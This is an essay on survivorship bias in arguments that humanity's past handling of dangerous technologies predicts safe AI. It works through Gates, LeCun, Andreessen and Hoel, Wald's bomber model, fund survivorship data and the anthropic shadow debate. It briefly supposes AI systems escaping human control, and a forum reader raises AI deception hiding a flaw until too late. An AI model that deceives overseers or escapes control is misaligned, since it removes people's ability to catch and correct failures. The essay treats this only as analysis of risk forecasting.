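# Survivorship bias in citing historical successes as grounds for optimism about AI

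## The argument that past successes show AI can be managed

People who expect the world to manage the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) often cite earlier dangers that it managed. Governments phased out the chemicals that were thinning the ozone layer, programmers fixed a great deal of software before the year 2000, and no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. They argue that because people managed these technological dangers, they will probably manage AI too. Critics suspect this argument of survivorship bias, the error of treating cases that passed a selection process as typical of all the cases that went through it. If the examples were chosen only because they ended well, they don't show how often such dangers do.

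### Bill Gates in 2023 and 2026

In July 2023 Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates published an essay, *The risks of AI are real but manageable*. He wrote that "we have done it before", referring to earlier threats from new inventions, and called this record "the best reason to believe that we can manage the risks". His main example was the car, which he said had forced the public to adopt seat belts, speed limits and driver's licences, as Samantha Murphy Kelly reported for CNN. Gates expected turbulence at first but thought society would end up better off. *Bill Gates likens the rise of A.I. to nuclear weapons* (Pringle, 2023) took its headline from another comparison in the essay.

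Three years later Gates was much less comfortable. In August 2026 he published an essay, *The choices we make about AI now are critical*. In a shortened version, which the columnist Stu Bykofsky reposted as *Guest essay*, Gates writes that "analogies to the effects of past innovations are misleading". He says nobody has experience with a technology that spreads this quickly or that can think and move like a human. He rejects the stock comparison with the American move from farm work to office work because that change took several generations and created jobs that needed human cognition, which AI can replace. In *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition*, Axios quoted him from an interview as seeing "a very high chance of a net negative outcome" on the present course.

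This reversal is less clean than it looks. Gates's 2026 passage about misleading analogies is mostly about jobs, while his 2023 reassurance covered AI's risks in general. But his view of the larger risks also changed. He told the technology news site GeekWire that he used to think losing control of AI was a problem for many years from now, and that he is no longer convinced. He still cites history, and the international body he wants would borrow from nuclear weapons inspections, aviation rules and the ozone treaties. He now treats past successes as designs to copy, which doesn't require the optimism he drew from them in 2023.

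Mills (2026), in *Bill Gates Has a Spotty Vision About the Future*, replied within the week with a different lesson from history, which is that inventors are generally bad at predicting the effects of their technologies. That may be true, but it would count against Gates's reassurance in 2023 as much as against his alarm in 2026. It also raises the same question about sampling, since people repeat a famous inventor's wrong forecast far more often than a dull correct one.

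### Real dangers and imagined ones

In his 2023 essay, Gates acknowledged that cars were dangerous. Many people who cite history in favour of AI instead make an argument from overestimated fears: people feared earlier technologies that turned out to be safe, so AI is probably safe too.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made a similar argument in *Why AI will save the world* (2023), published by his investment firm, a16z. He wrote that every technology that matters "has sparked a moral panic", and he named electric lighting, automobiles, radio and the Internet. He conceded that many new technologies have led to bad outcomes, so he was not claiming that a panic proves there is nothing to fear.

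Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, gave a similar list in June 2023 at the Munk Debate in Toronto, where he argued against the motion that AI research poses an existential threat. He said that Socrates thought writing would ruin people's memories, that the Catholic Church opposed the printing press, and that people once warned that passengers would be unable to breathe on a train going 50 kilometres an hour. LeCun told the audience that "everybody has said this kind of thing" at every technological or cultural change.

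Both men referred their audiences to the Pessimists Archive, a website that collects old newspaper clippings of mistaken alarm about new technology. The site can't be used to judge how often warnings of serious harm are right, because it includes only those that proved unfounded. It excludes early warnings about asbestos, for example, because they were correct.

LeCun also used the argument from past successes in an interview with The Hub (2023), a Canadian outlet, before the same debate. He compared making AI safe to making turbojets safe. Engineers spent enormous resources on the safety of jet engines, and he argued that this is why people now fly without worry. He added a third sort of case, the nuclear-powered cars and rockets of the 1950s, which he said never arrived because they were too dangerous. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist on his side of the debate, agreed in her own interview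 that society had found ways to regulate the gene-editing tool CRISPR, and said she thought it would do the same with AI.

The two arguments are easy to confuse because both conclude that AI will turn out fine and both cite a list of old technologies. The car appears on both lists, as a real danger on Gates's and as a moral panic on Andreessen's. Both descriptions can be true of different fears (that cars would kill people, that cars would wreck society), but the same fear cannot count both as a danger that people controlled and as a danger that never existed. The arguments also lead to different practical advice. If AI is like the jet engine, somebody has to do decades of expensive work, whereas nobody has to do anything if fears about AI are like the fear that train passengers would be unable to breathe.

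### The steps of each argument

Written out, the argument from past successes has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People have usually managed dangers like this one.
2. AI is a danger like this one.
3. So people will probably manage AI.

The argument from overestimated fears has the same shape:

1. People have usually overestimated the dangers of new technologies.
2. AI is a new technology.
3. So people are probably overestimating the dangers of AI.

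The problem with the argument about fears lies almost entirely in its opening premise. Writing, printing and trains support that premise only because someone picked them for having turned out safe. They show that people overestimated the dangers of technologies that turned out safe, which is true by definition. Applying this to AI requires already knowing that AI is safe.

The argument from past successes is stronger, but it can fail in more ways. "Usually" is a claim about frequency, so it needs a denominator. That denominator is the number of cases in the reference class, the set of past cases with which someone compares a new case to estimate its chances. The success rate, or base rate of success, is the share of those cases that people managed successfully. Gates's essay gave examples but did not specify a reference class. Cars belong in a class of "products that injure their users and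 bystanders" but hardly in one of "technologies that might end civilisation", and there is no reason to expect the two classes to have the same success rate.

The argument also depends on what counts as managing a danger. A loose standard, eventual control, requires only that deliberate action reduced or contained the danger, however late. A stricter standard, timely control, requires that people contained the danger before it did large or irreversible harm. Cars meet only the loose standard. American rules requiring seat belts in new cars took effect in 1968, sixty years after Ford began selling the Model T, and the World Health Organization estimates that road crashes still kill more than a million people a year worldwide.

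Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who argued for the motion at the Munk Debate, made a similar complaint about medicines. He told The Hub that AI companies ask the public to trust them, as drug companies did until their products had killed a lot of people and governments stepped in. His dates were loose, but he was right that the deaths came before the rules. The US Congress first required evidence of a drug's safety before sale in 1938, after a liquid medicine had killed about a hundred people the year before, and it tightened the law in 1962 after the thalidomide disaster. Regulating after the deaths is tolerable when the harm stops at a hundred people, but it is no use against a danger that could kill everyone, because nobody would be left to regulate.

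A case can also pass either test even if the people who acted made no difference. Crediting them requires knowing what would have happened if they had not acted. If the danger would have faded anyway, the case is evidence of luck, or of a danger smaller than it looked.

Gates now attacks the second premise, that AI resembles the earlier dangers, by citing the speed of adoption and the replacement of human thought. Even if both premises hold, the conclusion is only that AI will probably be managed. A success rate of 80% would justify that conclusion and still leave a one-in-five chance of failure. A success rate also counts for little once better evidence about the particular case is available. Gates told GeekWire that people in AI used to name certain points at which the industry would stop and think: easier bioweapons, easier cyberattacks, emotional dependence on machines, mass job losses,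 and loss of control. He said the industry is now crossing all of them without stopping. If he is right, that matters more to a forecast about AI than the history of seat belts does.

### Wald's aircraft

The standard illustration of survivorship bias comes from the Second World War. Bombers returned with holes clustered in some parts of the aircraft, and the natural plan was to armour those parts. Abraham Wald, a mathematician in the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University, pointed out that this evidence came only from aircraft that had made it back. Few of them had holes in the engine because bombers hit there tended to crash, so the engine needed the armour. Retellings have embellished the story a good deal, and Wald's actual memoranda of 1943 are mostly algebra.

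In one worked example, 400 aircraft set out and 380 return. Of the 380, 320 have no hits, 32 have one, 20 have two, 4 have three, 2 have four and 2 have five. These aircraft survived all 102 hits, so anyone who studied only them would conclude that hits are harmless.

Wald brought in the missing 20. He assumed that enemy fire accounted for all of them and that every hit was equally dangerous. Let q be the chance that an aircraft survives a hit. An aircraft survives two hits with chance q², so each one that lands with two holes stands for 1/q² aircraft that met that much fire, some of which went down. Add up all such groups and the total must equal the number that took off:

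320 + 32/q + 20/q² + 4/q³ + 2/q⁴ + 2/q⁵ = 400

The solution is q ≈ 0.85, so about one hit in seven brings down an aircraft, even though no fatal hits are visible in the sample.

A list of dangers that people managed is like those 102 hits. Its success rate is 100% regardless of what happened to the dangers left off it. Wald could correct his sample because the air force knew how many aircraft had taken off. No comparable record exists for technological dangers, and the selection effects (processes that make some cases more likely than others to enter the sample) are harder to trace than the anti-aircraft fire that shaped Wald's sample.

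A defender of LeCun can reasonably reply that the turbojet was not just a lucky case, because it became safe through a known process in which engines failed, engineers found out why, and they built better ones. Most technologies have far more dangerous designs than safe ones, and people find the safe ones by trial and error. This argument relies on how technologies become safe, not on how many have done so. LeCun expects AI to develop the same way. He told The Hub that it would begin with systems much less intelligent than humans, running in a closed test environment where people can switch them off. The argument therefore depends on whether people will be able to see and survive AI's failures, as they can when an engine bursts on a test stand. The history of jet engines can't settle that question, and neither can pointing out survivorship bias, since doing so removes a reason to think AI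 is safe without giving any reason to think it is dangerous.

### Possible and likely

The writer Erik Hoel, who trained as a neuroscientist, makes another slip that is easy to miss while arguing for alarm about AI. He published *I am Bing, and I am evil* in his newsletter, The Intrinsic Perspective, in 2023, after Microsoft released a chatbot that threatened and berated its users. Hoel looks back at two earlier threats to the whole species. Armies have dropped only two nuclear bombs in war, and nine countries have nuclear weapons. On climate change, he reads the forecasts as showing that collective action has reduced the likely warming by 2100 to around 3°C, which could still mean a humanitarian crisis. He would accept "solid Ds" as humanity's grades on both, since any passing grade is enough when failing means there is no future. He concludes from this history that collective action "can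 avert, or at least, mitigate, existential threats".

Hoel's claim is about what is possible, and the evidence is roughly good enough to support it, even though neither danger is over. He is answering people who think coordination on AI is hopeless, and one success is enough to rebut the view that success is impossible. He says that someone in 1970 could have made any number of armchair arguments that the world would never act together on climate.

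Near the end, the essay shifts to claiming that activism to slow or limit AI "will work, just as it has before with other threats". This is a claim about what is likely, and two middling grades do not come close to supporting it. Suppose someone can name three dangers that people brought under control. If four dangers of that kind arose, the success rate is 75%. If thirty arose, it is 10%. The three successes are the same in both cases, so the rate can't be worked out without counting the failures. Hoel's forecast is also conditional, because he thinks collective action comes only from panic and outrage. He therefore needs the success rate for dangers that frightened people into acting. That rate may be a good deal higher than the rate for dangers in general, but it is weak evidence about AI if people stay calm.

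Gates's 2023 sentence falls between the two claims. Its literal meaning is that people *can* manage the risks, and survivorship bias doesn't weaken that claim, because a single bomber that lands with a hole in its engine proves that bombers can survive engine hits. But he offered the record of past successes as the best reason for confidence, in an essay meant to reassure, and a bomber crew would need to know about the missing aircraft before feeling reassured.

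## How remembering successes more than failures inflates the success rate

People who cite past dangers usually remember some of the failures but a larger share of the successes. The effect on the apparent success rate is easy to calculate.

### A formula for the bias

Let p be the true success rate in the reference class. Let a be the chance that people remember and cite a given success, and b the chance that they remember and cite a given failure. Out of N dangers, people managed pN and failed to manage (1 − p)N. They cite about paN of the successes and (1 − p)bN of the failures. N cancels, so the share of successes among the cited cases is

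pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

Suppose people managed 40 dangers out of 100, and now cite 80% of the successes but only 20% of the failures, so p = 0.4, a = 0.8 and b = 0.2. They cite 32 successes and 12 failures. Anyone who counts those cases gets a success rate of 32/44, or 73%, even though the true rate is 40% and every case is reported accurately.

Anyone who knows a and b can undo the damage. Each cited success stands for 1/0.8 = 1.25 successes, and each cited failure stands for 1/0.2 = 5 failures. That gives 32 × 1.25 = 40 successes and 12 × 5 = 60 failures, so the true rate is 40% again. In general, if s is the share of successes among the cited cases,

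p = sb / (sb + (1 − s)a)

Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting. Wald used the same idea when he let each bomber that landed with two holes stand for 1/q² bombers.

The bias is easier to see in odds. In the example, the true odds of success are 40 to 60, and the odds among the cited cases are 32 to 12, which is four times as high. That factor of four is a/b, and the size of the bias depends only on this ratio. If people forget 95% of successes and 95% of failures, a equals b and there is no bias, although a short list will still be off by chance. If b is larger than a, the bias reverses. With the values of a and b swapped in the example, people would cite 8 successes and 48 failures, so a true rate of 40% would look like 14%. This reversal could easily happen with dangers, since disasters get news coverage.

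The trouble is that nobody knows a/b for technological dangers, and the answer depends heavily on it:

| a/b (how many times as likely people are to cite a success as a failure) | True success rate if 73% of cited cases are successes |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 91% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 57% |
| 4 | 40% |
| 10 | 21% |

Dahl (2026) ran into the same difficulty with published research papers, which leave out the many ideas that researchers drop or reviewers reject. He could explain how to reweight the papers to recover the original pool of ideas, but he couldn't do it because nobody had measured how likely each kind of idea was to be published.

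If a list includes no failures, then b = 0, the formula gives 100% for any true rate above zero, and no weighting can recover the missing failures.

### What happens when closed funds disappear

Investment funds are good for measuring the effect because there are records of how many started. Funds that do badly tend to close or merge into others, so a database of current funds omits them.

In *US Active/Passive Barometer*, Armour, Gorbatikov and Kowara (2026) followed 485 actively managed American funds that invest broadly in large companies for the 20 years to the end of 2025. Only 36.5% of the funds survived, and 6.4% both survived and beat the average comparable index fund. Someone who looked only at the surviving funds would find a success rate of about 17.5%, nearly three times the rate among all 485. In the formula, p is 0.064, a is 1, and b, the share of unsuccessful funds that stayed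 open, is about 0.32. The value of a is 1 only because the definition of success requires a fund to survive. A fund that was ahead when it merged into another counts as a failure, so a broader definition could give a higher true rate.

The bias also inflates average returns. *Mutual Fund Survivorship* (Carhart, Carpenter and colleagues, 2002) covers 2,071 American share funds from 1962 to 1995, of which 725 had disappeared by the end. Those 725 had done worse than the survivors by about 4 percentage points a year. Leaving them out overstated the average annual return by 0.07 points in samples covering one year, 0.37 points in samples covering five, and about 1 point in samples longer than 15 years. An extra point a year compounds to roughly 35% over three decades. In an earlier paper with the same title, Carhart (1997) cited other researchers' estimates of between 0.2 and 1.4 points, so the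 size of the bias depends a good deal on the data and on how long a fund must last to be included.

The bias grows with time because funds usually close after several bad years, not one. The database still includes funds that have just had their first bad year, but it is probably missing the records of funds that had a bad run twenty years ago and have since closed.

Recent figures on investment funds fit this pattern. In *U.S. Persistence Scorecard*, Ganti, Di Gioia and colleagues (2026) ranked American share funds by five-year returns and checked them five years later. Of the worst-performing quarter of funds, 23% had merged or closed, compared with 10% of the best quarter. That gap alone would inflate a success rate only slightly. If 90% of successes and 77% of failures survived, a true success rate of 40% would look like 44%. But more failures disappear over longer periods. In *Measuring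 the Managers*, Ganti (2026) reports that in one large category, most funds that lagged the index over one year were still open, while most that lagged it over 20 years had closed.

Stories about past dangers may go through a similar process. If successes were 1.2 times as likely as failures to survive each retelling, from newspaper to textbook to essay about AI, the ratio of successes to failures would more than quadruple after eight retellings. The figure of 1.2 is invented, but small biases can compound in this way into a large one without anyone strongly preferring happy endings.

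Successes can drop out of a sample too. Ranse (2025), in *Survivorship Bias in Emerging Market Small-Cap Indices*, estimated which 1,437 stocks had belonged to an Indian index of small companies over nine years. The current members had returned 26.17% a year, compared with 21.23% for all 1,437. But a third of the 1,437 had left because they grew too big for the index. The exact figures are uncertain because Ranse had to infer past membership from the value of shares traded. People may similarly forget dangers that were handled so well that nobody has had to think about them since.

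### Wrong lessons as well as wrong rates

Selection can also mislead people about *why* the successes succeeded. Managers learn from the firms they can see, which are mostly those that did well enough to stay in business. Jerker Denrell argued in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003) that risky practices can look profitable among the survivors even if they make no difference to performance across all firms.

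Suppose 100 cautious firms each earn 5% a year. Of 100 bold firms, 50 earn 25%, while the other 50 lose 15% and shut down. The average return is 5% in both groups. But a business writer who looks only at the surviving firms finds cautious ones earning 5% and bold ones earning 25%, and wrongly concludes that boldness raises returns.

Denrell got the idea at a seminar about people who had founded several companies, as Krakovsky (2004) reported for Stanford's business school. The speaker praised the founders' persistence and their ability to win over sceptics. It struck Denrell that people also need those qualities to fail spectacularly, since a bad project loses the most money when its founder won't give up and keeps persuading others to fund it. He didn't think better data would solve the whole problem because, he told Krakovsky, even people who know as much about a failure as about a success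 call the same decision visionary if it worked and reckless if it didn't.

This is a problem for Gates, who now treats past successes as designs to copy. Knowing whether inspections, safety rules and treaties are worth copying requires checking how often dangers got out of control despite them. A list of successes leaves out those cases, even if it describes each success accurately.

The political scientist Barbara Geddes found the same mistake in research on countries. *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (Geddes 1990) takes three respected arguments based on cases chosen by their outcome and tests them on cases chosen another way. One was that repressing workers helps poor countries grow. Its supporters usually studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, which had all grown fast while their governments kept unions weak. Geddes scored developing countries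 on a four-point scale of labour repression and compared the scores with growth from 1960 to 1982. In this wider sample the relationship disappeared, and many slow-growing countries had repressed their workers just as much.

She also tried the comparison on East Asia alone, where repression did seem to help. East Asian economies had grown by an average of 5.2% a year, against 2.2% in Latin America and 1.0% in Africa, so choosing the region meant selecting for fast growth. People who cite technological successes can likewise select for success without hand-picking examples. Someone who draws every example from aviation has chosen a field with unusually strong safety rules, even if they choose fairly within it.

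Geddes then tested the sociologist Theda Skocpol's theory of revolutions, which was based mainly on France, Russia and China. The theory holds, in part, that military pressure from abroad sets off the revolutionary crisis. Geddes looked at Latin American countries that had the social conditions the theory requires. She found seven defeats in war with no revolution in the next 20 years, two revolutions without a recent defeat, and one case, Bolivia, that fitted the theory.

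The third was about where to end a history. The economist Albert Hirschman had suggested that countries eventually learn to control inflation. His study of Chile stopped in 1961, after two years in which inflation had fallen to 5% and 10%, but it soon climbed again. A history of a technological danger can go wrong in the same way if its author stops while things are going well.

Geddes did not claim to have disproved any of the three arguments. She described her tests as rough, and she thought cases chosen by outcome were ideal for working out how something happens and for suggesting explanations, though they can't test those explanations. She also warned that even a random sample fails if the failed cases no longer exist. A study of eighteenth-century states, for instance, would miss those that had fallen to rivals because they lacked some earlier military innovation. A sample drawn from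 historical records would likewise miss any danger that left nobody to record it.

### The charge against LeCun and Andreessen

In 2023, Effective Altruism Forum member stepanlos accused LeCun and Andreessen of survivorship bias in a post called *AI Risk and Survivorship Bias*. According to stepanlos, their examples of fire, writing, printing, trains and computers all turned out safe. Technologies whose critics were right, such as passenger airships, some food additives that cause cancer, and certain pesticides, could never have made the list. The post concludes that the argument from overestimated fears assumes what it is meant to prove.

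The complaint about the list is correct. Let p now stand for the share of fears about technology that proved exaggerated. Because the list has b = 0, it would look the same whether p were 95% or 5%.

The accusation of circularity goes a bit too far. Someone could take every warning about a new technology in a set of newspapers from 1900 to 1950 and check how many came true. If nine in ten proved false, LeCun's argument would have some force without assuming anything about AI. The form of the argument is therefore fine, but it lacks a fair sample. The post dismisses the possibility that most technologies are safe from the start, on the ground that nobody would then have needed to set up regulators. But people could need regulators to deal with the few dangerous technologies even if most were safe.

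The meaning of "safe" is also unclear. Collier and Mahoney (1996), in *Insights and Pitfalls*, noted that disagreements over the outcome under study sometimes hold up discussions of selection bias in case studies, and that has happened here. Fire has burned down cities, so it counts as safe only in the sense that people learned to control it, which doesn't mean that fearing it was silly.

One reader used that difference to make a better defence, replying in the comments that people had made these technologies safe by repeated correction, much as LeCun said of turbojets. Engine fires have destroyed every type of vehicle, and engineers responded with firewalls and fire-suppression systems, which even fighter jets carry despite the weight. The reader argued that people could do the same with AI *if* they can try many designs and clean up after the bad ones, but saw deception as a serious problem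 because it could hide a flaw until late.

In reply, stepanlos said that one could just as easily argue the reverse: many new technologies, such as airships, are unsafe and impossible to correct by trial and error; AI is a new technology; so AI is probably unsafe and impossible to correct. The reversal works against anyone who relies on a list of corrected technologies, because the opposite list is just as easy to write. (Airships are a poor example, since builders made them safer by replacing hydrogen with helium.) But the reversal doesn't answer the reader, who had described a process and a condition for it to work. Swapping the examples doesn't show whether AI meets that condition.

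Historical successes picked out by survivorship bias therefore don't show that people usually make a dangerous technology safe, but they still show that people *can*. As stepanlos says, pointing out the bias also doesn't make AI any more dangerous. Someone who put the chance of AI turning out well at 50%, and moved to 80% after hearing about Socrates and the trains, should go back to 50%, not down to 20%.

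## Whether humanity's survival hides how large past dangers were

Nobody would be left to record a disaster that killed everyone, so every list of past dangers comes from a planet where humans survived. Survival is probably still some evidence of how large those dangers were, though some people infer that it is worthless, and that eighty years without a nuclear war are no guide to how likely one was. But it is weaker evidence than it sounds, and disasters that nearly happened are often more informative.

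### The anthropic shadow

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) named this worry and formalised it mathematically in *Anthropic Shadow*. A severe enough catastrophe removes all observers and may stop new ones from evolving for millions of years. The anthropic shadow is the set of past catastrophes that nobody could observe because they would have left no observers. For example, geologists could never find the crater of a 100-kilometre asteroid that struck in the last million years, however common such asteroids are. The paper deals mainly with natural dangers, because the distant past provides little information about man-made ones such as nuclear war and AI.

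Its simplest model has one period of time and one possible catastrophe, such as the eruption of a supervolcano. The catastrophe happens with probability P, and if it happens, humanity survives with probability Q. People can be alive afterwards in two ways. Either nothing happened, which has probability 1 − P, or the volcano erupted and they survived, which has probability PQ. So the probability that survivors have an eruption in their past is

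PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

This is lower than P whenever eruptions can be fatal. Dividing P by it gives what Ćirković and colleagues call the overconfidence parameter:

(1 − P + PQ) / Q

In their example, the chance of an eruption (P) is 0.5 and the chance that a population survives one (Q) is 0.1. Out of 1,000 planets like Earth, 500 would have no eruption. The other 500 would have one, and 50 of their populations would survive. That leaves 550 inhabited planets, of which 50, or one in eleven, have an eruption in their past. The true chance was one in two, 5.5 times as high.

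The ratio grows without limit as Q approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for events that would certainly kill everyone. They apply this to an argument by the physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees. Hut and Rees had reassured people about particle colliders by pointing out that more energetic cosmic rays have struck the Earth and Moon for 4.5 billion years without destroying them. On the shadow view, this record is not reassuring, because nobody would be here to discuss it if the rays had done so. Ćirković had already used the same model in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) to argue that Earth's past can't show whether its history of catastrophes is typical of habitable planets.

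The 2010 paper also plots known craters by size and age. Large recent craters are missing, as expected if there is an anthropic shadow, but they would also be missing if large asteroids were rare. In *Anthropic shadow, or the dark dusk of disaster*, a LessWrong discussion of the paper, a reader replotted the crater data and found even less sign of the effect.

### Thomas's reply

Teruji Thomas, a philosopher at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that the record needs no such correction. In Thomas's view, what people should believe depends on the evidence they have, and the fact that they could not have had different evidence doesn't matter in itself.

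His main case, Supervolcano, extends the one-event model over many generations. Before each generation there is a chance P of an eruption, and life survives each eruption with chance Q. Jack, who lives after a great many generations, knows Q and wants to estimate P. The geological record shows how often eruptions have happened, none of which ended life. Thomas says that Jack should take the observed frequency at face value, as he would if he were tossing a coin to estimate its chance of landing heads.

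Thomas shows this in stages, building on the coin example. In Barking Dog, Jacob tosses a coin many times to measure its bias. His dog has a known chance of barking each time she sees heads, but she never barks. If Jacob hadn't counted the heads, her silence would suggest that there were few. Once he has counted k heads, the chance of her silence is Q^k, where Q is the chance that she stays silent when she sees heads. That chance is the same whatever the coin's bias, so her silence gives him no further information about the coin.

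In The Martians, Jill lives on Mars, where volcanoes threaten nobody, and studies Earth's record from there. Eruptions correspond to heads, and extinction to barking. Jill would exist whatever happened on Earth, so she could observe even an eruption that killed everyone there, and she too should trust the observed frequency. Jack has the same evidence about Earth, except that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill. Neither fact is more likely at one eruption rate than at another, so Jack should also trust the record.

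The step from the dog to the Martians is the most open to dispute. Unlike a dog's bark, a fatal eruption changes how many people ever live, and that number is relevant under some theories of how people should reason about their own place among all observers. Thomas thinks that in ordinary situations people should match their beliefs to known chances, even if such theories imply otherwise, but he expects disagreement.

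The figure of 5.5 is correct, but it answers a different question. If Jack already knew that P was 1/2, he should expect the record of a surviving planet to show eruptions in only one period out of eleven. Jack doesn't know P, though, and has to work backwards from the record. Suppose he finds one eruption in eleven periods and is choosing between P = 1/2 and P = 1/11, with Q still 0.1:

| | If P = 1/2 | If P = 1/11 |
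|---|---|---|
| Chance of surviving all eleven periods | 0.14% | 39% |
| Chance of exactly one eruption, given survival | 39% | 9.9% |
| Chance of both | 0.054% | 3.9% |

The shadow seems to appear in the middle row. Among survivors, a single eruption fits the higher rate better, by 3.9 to 1. But survival itself favours the lower rate by about 281 to 1, so together they favour the lower rate by about 72 to 1. Jack would get the same odds by counting eruptions and ignoring survival, because the two effects of survival cancel. In Thomas's view, people who correct for the shadow use the middle row and forget the top one, as a doctor might read a test result and forget how rare the disease is.

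The anthropic shadow looks much like ordinary survivorship bias. Thomas illustrates that bias with a researcher, David, who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet and notes that none of them has had a fatal heart attack. This is little or no evidence for the diet, because David looked for people who had reached 100 and would have found some even if the diet were unhealthy. If he had instead picked ten young people on the diet at random and all ten had lived to 100, that would be good evidence for it, although the ten survivors would look the same in both studies.

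Wald's sample of returning bombers resembles the centenarians. It is less obvious which of David's studies humanity's position resembles. Thomas doesn't claim an exact match with either, and he needs Jill's case to show that survival counts as evidence.

### Guns, planets and observers

Two forum posts had already reached Thomas's conclusion with different arguments. Toby Crisford (2022), in *Against Anthropic Shadow*, asked whether extinction is special because nobody can observe their own non-existence. He imagined Russian roulette with two guns, one that fires 999 times in 1,000 and one that fires once in 1,000. A player picks a gun at random, pulls the trigger and lives. If survival carries no information about which gun the player picked, the player should be happy to switch guns for a second round.

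Jonas Moss, a reader, defended the view that the player learns nothing. Crisford replied that someone who keeps the same gun has about a 50% chance of surviving both rounds, while someone who switches has about a 0.1% chance, because switching guarantees using the dangerous gun once. Moss accepted that treating existence as certain leads to incoherent choices, and withdrew his defence. *Anthropically blind*, a 2023 LessWrong post, likewise argues that reasoning from the anthropic shadow is inconsistent on reflection.

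Crisford found that the anthropic shadow returns under two assumptions. The first is that there are so many inhabited planets that some would have survivors however dangerous planets are. The second is that people should reason as if they were drawn at random from only those observers who live at the same point in their planet's history. A defender could accept both assumptions, since the universe has plenty of planets and every theory of this kind has some strange consequence. But nobody knows what "the same point" means for aliens. It could mean 4.5 billion years after the planet formed, or 100,000 years after its inhabitants began to use language. The result depends heavily on that choice, so it is a poor basis for adjusting real estimates of risk.

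A more limited defence is that observers take a long time to develop. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used the 200,000-year record of human survival to put an upper bound on the natural risk of extinction, and then tested how far a selection effect could weaken that bound. The effect is small if humans could have become capable of science early by chance, because survivors on a very dangerous planet would then typically have a short history. If science always takes 200,000 years to develop, every scientist will find a record at least that long, however dangerous the planet. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think such a fixed delay implausible. Thomas thinks that no correction is needed even with a fixed delay, because humanity still had to survive it.

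### What surviving the Cold War shows

Jessica Taylor (2023) applied the dispute to the Cold War in *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too*. She imagined two equally likely kinds of world, one where a cold war has a 99% chance of causing human extinction and one where the chance is 10%. Survival is 90 times as likely in the safer world (90% against 1%), so for people who find themselves alive after a cold war, the probability that they live in the more dangerous world falls from 50% to about 1%.

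Taylor checked this under the two main assumptions about observers. Under the self-sampling assumption, people reason as if they were a random observer in whichever universe exists. Under the self-indication assumption, they also give more prior weight to universes with more observers. The dangerous worlds then start with a probability of 43.6%, because extinction leaves them with fewer people, but their final probability is 1% under both assumptions.

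That result seems to strongly support optimism because it compares a moderate danger with near-certain extinction. If the more dangerous world had a 30% chance of extinction instead of 99%, survival would lower the probability that we were in that world only from 50% to 44%. Surviving one cold war is excellent evidence that cold wars aren't almost always fatal, but it barely helps distinguish a 10% risk from a 30% risk, and either would be appalling to take.

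The shadow also applies poorly to nuclear war because a nuclear war would probably leave survivors. Taylor credits Michael Vassar with the point that people on a planet prone to such wars should expect to find traces of earlier ones. Even under the 2010 formula, the overconfidence ratio would be only 1.03 if nuclear war had a 50% chance of happening and humanity had a 95% chance of surviving it.

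A defender of the anthropic shadow can reply that it doesn't require total extinction. If nuclear war killed 95% of people wherever it happened, and there were many worlds like this one, most of the people looking back would live in worlds that had avoided it. But this argument depends on both the many worlds and a rule for picking observers, so it has the same problem as Crisford's planets. The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is therefore real but weak evidence in the optimists' favour.

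### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have become a catastrophe but did not. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, US Navy ships dropped small depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59, which carried a nuclear torpedo, to the surface. In the best-known version, published in the magazine Nautilus, two of the three senior officers thought a full attack was under way and wanted to fire the torpedo at an American aircraft carrier, but the third, Vasili Arkhipov, vetoed it. Accounts differ on how close the crew came to firing it. Vadim Orlov, who was on board, recalled that the captain ordered the torpedo made ready in a rage, then calmed down after talking to Arkhipov and the political officer.

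On 26 September 1983 Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre when its satellite system reported one American missile launch, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm, though he said years later that he had put the odds of that at about fifty-fifty. He thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, he distrusted the new system, and ground radar showed nothing. Sunlight on high clouds had triggered the alarm.

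In a less famous case, with no enemy involved, an American B-52 carrying two hydrogen bombs broke up over North Carolina in January 1961. A government weapons engineer who reviewed the accident in 1969 concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented one of the bombs from exploding.

Near misses give information about the separate steps that could lead to a catastrophe, while survival shows only that the whole sequence was never completed. Martin Hellman, an engineer who applies the methods of reactor safety to nuclear deterrence, treats crises as parts of accident chains that can lead to war. Suppose that a false alarm as bad as Petrov's happens once in 20 years, that duty officers report half of these alarms as real, and that leaders respond to a fifth of those reports by launching missiles. The yearly chance of war by this route is then 1/20 × 1/2 × 1/5, or 0.5%. A world with that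 risk would still get through a 40-year cold war about four times in five, so survival alone would hardly reveal the risk, but a record of false alarms would at least show how often the first step happens.

The later numbers are much harder to estimate. As Hellman notes, a reactor's cooling pump either works or fails, but crises come in every degree of severity. Nobody knows what Petrov's superiors would have done if he had reported an attack, and they might well have waited.

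Thomas's toy model differs from the real problem because Jack knows the chance of surviving an eruption and needs only to count eruptions. With nuclear crises, people mainly want to know how likely each one is to lead to war, and surviving several crises is evidence about that.

### Luck or safeguards

Many people who lived through the missile crisis credited luck. Nautilus quotes Dean Acheson, a former US secretary of state, calling the outcome "plain dumb luck". Hatfield's *Luck in war* pairs a similar remark by Robert McNamara, the defence secretary during the crisis, with a claim by Donald Rumsfeld, a later defence secretary, that resolve and courage won the Cold War. The two claims could both be true, since a country can show great resolve and still need luck to avoid a nuclear war.

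The political scientist Benoît Pelopidas, who takes luck more seriously than most, worries that overconfidence in our control of nuclear crises is itself dangerous. A government that credits its own management for an outcome that depended on chance has little reason to change anything before the next crisis. *The unbearable lightness of luck* (2017) reviews research on how far anyone can predict or control a nuclear crisis, and examines three failures to learn from past ones. It treats France as a country where some sources of overconfidence are especially strong.

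Arkhipov acted well, but luck still mattered, because the Soviet navy had sent four submarines towards Cuba and he was aboard only one of them.

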